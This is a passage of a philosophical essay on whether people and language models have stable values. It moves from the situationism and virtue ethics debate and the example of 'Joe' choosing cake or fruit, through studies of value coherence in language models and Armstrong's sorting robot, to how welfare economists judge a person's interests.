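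The disagreement is partly about which situations are similar. Snow, in *Virtue as Social Intelligence*, uses Mischel and Shoda's work to argue that the experiments behind Doris's view should have compared situations that mean the same thing to the person in them, rather than situations that are objectively alike. If Child 28 sees a friendly approach as a threat, then it is consistent for the child to respond aggressively to both threats and friendly approaches.

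A person may choose differently in two situations because she saw them differently. But we could excuse any inconsistency this way, so we need evidence of how she saw them other than the behaviour we are trying to explain. The camp researchers had some such evidence, because they chose their situations by listening to how people at the camp described one another.

Their results fall somewhere between Snow's view and Doris's. Being teased, warned and punished are all unpleasant, but many children responded to each in a different and stable way, so a broad trait such as "reacts badly to unpleasant treatment" would miss much of the pattern. Teasing can happen in a cabin, at dinner or on the playing field, so a disposition triggered by teasing is narrower than a virtue but much wider than a habit tied to one place.

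*Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* defends a conception of character as a more or less integrated set of desires, beliefs and goals. It describes the traditional virtue ethics view that people behave inconsistently because obstacles in their thinking or motivation prevent them from achieving a fully integrated character. This view partly resembles the interference reading, but it doesn't suppose that everyone already has a consistent set of values for the obstacles to interfere with.

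Doris imagines a man so shy that he never manages to act on his friendliness. The man may be friendly underneath, but whoever says so bears the burden of proof. Friends who think Joe really values his health can meet this burden by pointing out that he orders fruit whenever he is alone. If he ate cake at every meal, they would need much better evidence.

### Do language models have stable values?

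Computer scientists are having a similar argument about language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tried to fit a single scale of value to each model's answers. The fit was better for more capable models, and they concluded that coherent preferences emerge as models grow. Khan and colleagues (2025) tested the survey methods that researchers use to find out which culture's values a model shares. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), Li reports that these methods failed in three ways: a model's answers changed with the design of the test, its answers on some issues didn't predict its answers on others, and researchers couldn't reliably steer it towards a particular culture's outlook by prompting it.

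The two sets of findings are compatible, because one scale may fit a model's answers to one style of question while a different scale fits its answers to another. An experiment that used only one style would then make the model look more coherent than it is. Li also describes a 2024 study by Rozen and colleagues, in which models showed a coherent structure of values only when the researchers gave them a personality to adopt. If each personality reliably came with its own values, something like the alternating reading might fit. But if the answers depended on trivial details of wording, it would be doubtful whether they expressed values at all. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the results don't tell us how stable the answers of current models are.

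### Simplicity and prediction

If several readings fit what we have seen of Joe, we might choose the simplest, though it isn't always obvious which that is. If company changes only his choice of dessert, the conditional reading is simpler than the alternating reading, which gives him a second set of values. If company also changes how he spends money, whether he exercises and whom he finds dull, the conditional reading may need a separate condition for each change, while the alternating reading needs only one trigger. But if a single wish to fit in with his colleagues explains all of these changes, the conditional reading is again simpler.

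Prediction is a better guide than simplicity, since a simple reading of Joe's values is no use if it gets his choices wrong. But we can't always run the tests that would distinguish between readings, and we may be able to predict Joe's choices without knowing what would be good for him. An advertiser, for example, might know exactly when he will eat cake without knowing whether he would be better off not eating it.

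The alternating and interference readings sometimes make the same predictions about everything Joe orders. Suppose the sight of a cake, rather than company, triggers his pleasure-loving values. Both readings then predict that he will order cake when there is one on the table and fruit otherwise. They differ only about what he thinks while eating the cake. On the alternating reading he thinks it is worth it, and on the interference reading he thinks he is making a mistake.

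### What Joe endorses

So it is natural to ask Joe. The philosopher Daniel Hausman supposes that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, and concludes from this that Joe truly prefers fruit.

As DesRoches recounts, Infante and colleagues reply by adding detail to the story. Joe says that his health matters to him, but that life's small pleasures matter too. He admires people who stick to their resolutions, but thinks there are times to be spontaneous. Whenever he sees a cake, he has to decide whether this is one of those times, and his answer depends on what he happens to be attending to, which is the cake when he is in the cafeteria and his waist when he is in front of the mirror. He has made no obvious error of reasoning in either place, so Hausman needs a reason to believe what Joe says at the mirror over what he says in the cafeteria.

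DesRoches tries to identify what a person truly prefers using the idea of a value commitment. If Joe is committed to his health, he has positive feelings about it, believes he has good reasons to pursue it, and continues to pursue it in very different contexts and when he reflects on it. He treats this commitment as fixed when he plans, and the lunches that fit his plan are, for DesRoches, the ones he truly prefers. DesRoches claims only that satisfying such preferences is evidence that Joe is better off, not that well-being consists in satisfying them. DesRoches also grants that people don't have such preferences in every situation where they have to choose.

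The proposal works well if Joe still cares more about his health than about cake, all things considered, while he is reaching for the cake. But it doesn't answer Infante and colleagues, whose Joe has no such stable ranking. He may be committed to both his health and his pleasures, and sincerely rank them one way in the cafeteria and the other way in front of the mirror. If so, DesRoches's own definition implies that neither ranking is stable enough to be his true preference.

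Joe's preparations for future lunches can help us tell these men apart. DesRoches imagines that Joe drinks a litre of water before going in, to weaken his cravings. This is uncomfortable, so he probably wouldn't do it unless he wanted fruit at that moment. If he would also accept help in resisting the cake while he was looking at it, for instance by letting a friend take it away, we would have strong evidence for the interference reading. If he told the friend to put it back and meant it, the alternating reading would be more plausible. He might say that he meant it because of the craving, but then he should be willing to admit this later, and the Joe whom Infante and colleagues describe might not be.

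### Rules for combining preferences

When someone's preferences are inconsistent, an interpreter who wants a single answer has to combine them, and the answer may depend on the rule she uses. Stuart Armstrong, who studies how machines could learn what people want, illustrates this with an imaginary robot whose job is to sort "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) from a conveyor belt into separate bins. The robot has many small preferences about where these objects should be, and the strength of each preference varies with how one puts the question.

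One way of combining the robot's average answers gives it 10.46 points for each rube in the right bin and 8.60 for each blegg, with further gains and losses for objects on the belt. But the robot also has preferences about its preferences, such as wanting to treat rubes and bleggs more alike. If we use these to adjust the strengths of its preferences before combining them, and give less weight to preferences whose strength varies a lot, the robot gets 9 points for a rube and 8.40 for a blegg, and objects on the belt no longer affect its score.

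Suppose that strange objects start to arrive, and that the robot can press a button to stop them. If only the bins matter, it has no reason to press the button, because it can ignore the objects. If the belt matters too, it loses 4.44 points for every rube that leaves the room on the belt. Some of the strange objects might be rubes, so a cautious robot would have a reason to press the button. Two interpreters could therefore agree about all of the robot's small preferences and still disagree about whether the button is useful to it. Armstrong uses the robot's preferences about its own preferences to determine part of the method of interpretation, but the interpreter has to choose the rest.

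### The economist's own values

Welfare economists face this problem with people. Traditionally they have measured a person's welfare by how far she gets what she prefers, and have inferred her preferences from her choices. If her choices never depend on context, economists can hold both that whatever she chooses is better for her and that what is better for her stays the same across contexts. In Joe's case they must give up one of these principles. If whatever he chooses is better for him, then fruit is better when he is alone and cake is better when he is in company.

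Economists in this debate often use "context" in a narrow sense, for features that influence a choice but have no bearing on how good it is for the person. An economist who counts the presence of Joe's friends as context in this sense has already decided that sharing a cake with them doesn't make it any better for him. If she decides that sharing does make it better, his choices are no longer inconsistent. Either view may be right, but she can't tell which from his choices alone.

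Some economists try to rely on such judgements as little as possible. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one option as clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. This respects Joe's choices but gives Carolyn no advice about him, since he sometimes chooses one dish and sometimes the other. Thaler and Sunstein ask what he would choose with full attention, good information and complete self-control. They might tell Carolyn to move the cake, but Infante and colleagues object that even someone with all three might want different things in different contexts.

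Daniel Kahneman once proposed measuring how pleasant each moment of a person's life is and adding up the results by a fixed rule. Carolyn could then ignore Joe's choices and find out how he feels during and after each kind of lunch. But Joe might care more about how he remembers his lunches than about how they felt, and Kahneman himself later gave more importance to what people remember. Robert Sugden gives up the search for a hidden ranking. He thinks we should give people opportunities and hold them responsible for how they use them, so Carolyn should offer both dishes and let Joe choose. This works if Joe is happy with all his lunches, but it gives him little help if he keeps asking for it.

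Each of these economists judges Joe's interests using a view about what matters in a life, such as self-control, pleasure or freedom, and not just his behaviour. Carolyn should be open about her own view before she moves anything. She could also tell Joe she has noticed that he takes the cake when it is in front of him. If he didn't know this, his choice is weak evidence of what he values, because he might not want the position of a cake to decide his lunch. If he happily keeps eating cake after she tells him, she has less reason to interfere. But she can't assume that he approves just because he knows, since he may understand how seeing the cake affects him and still be unable to resist it.
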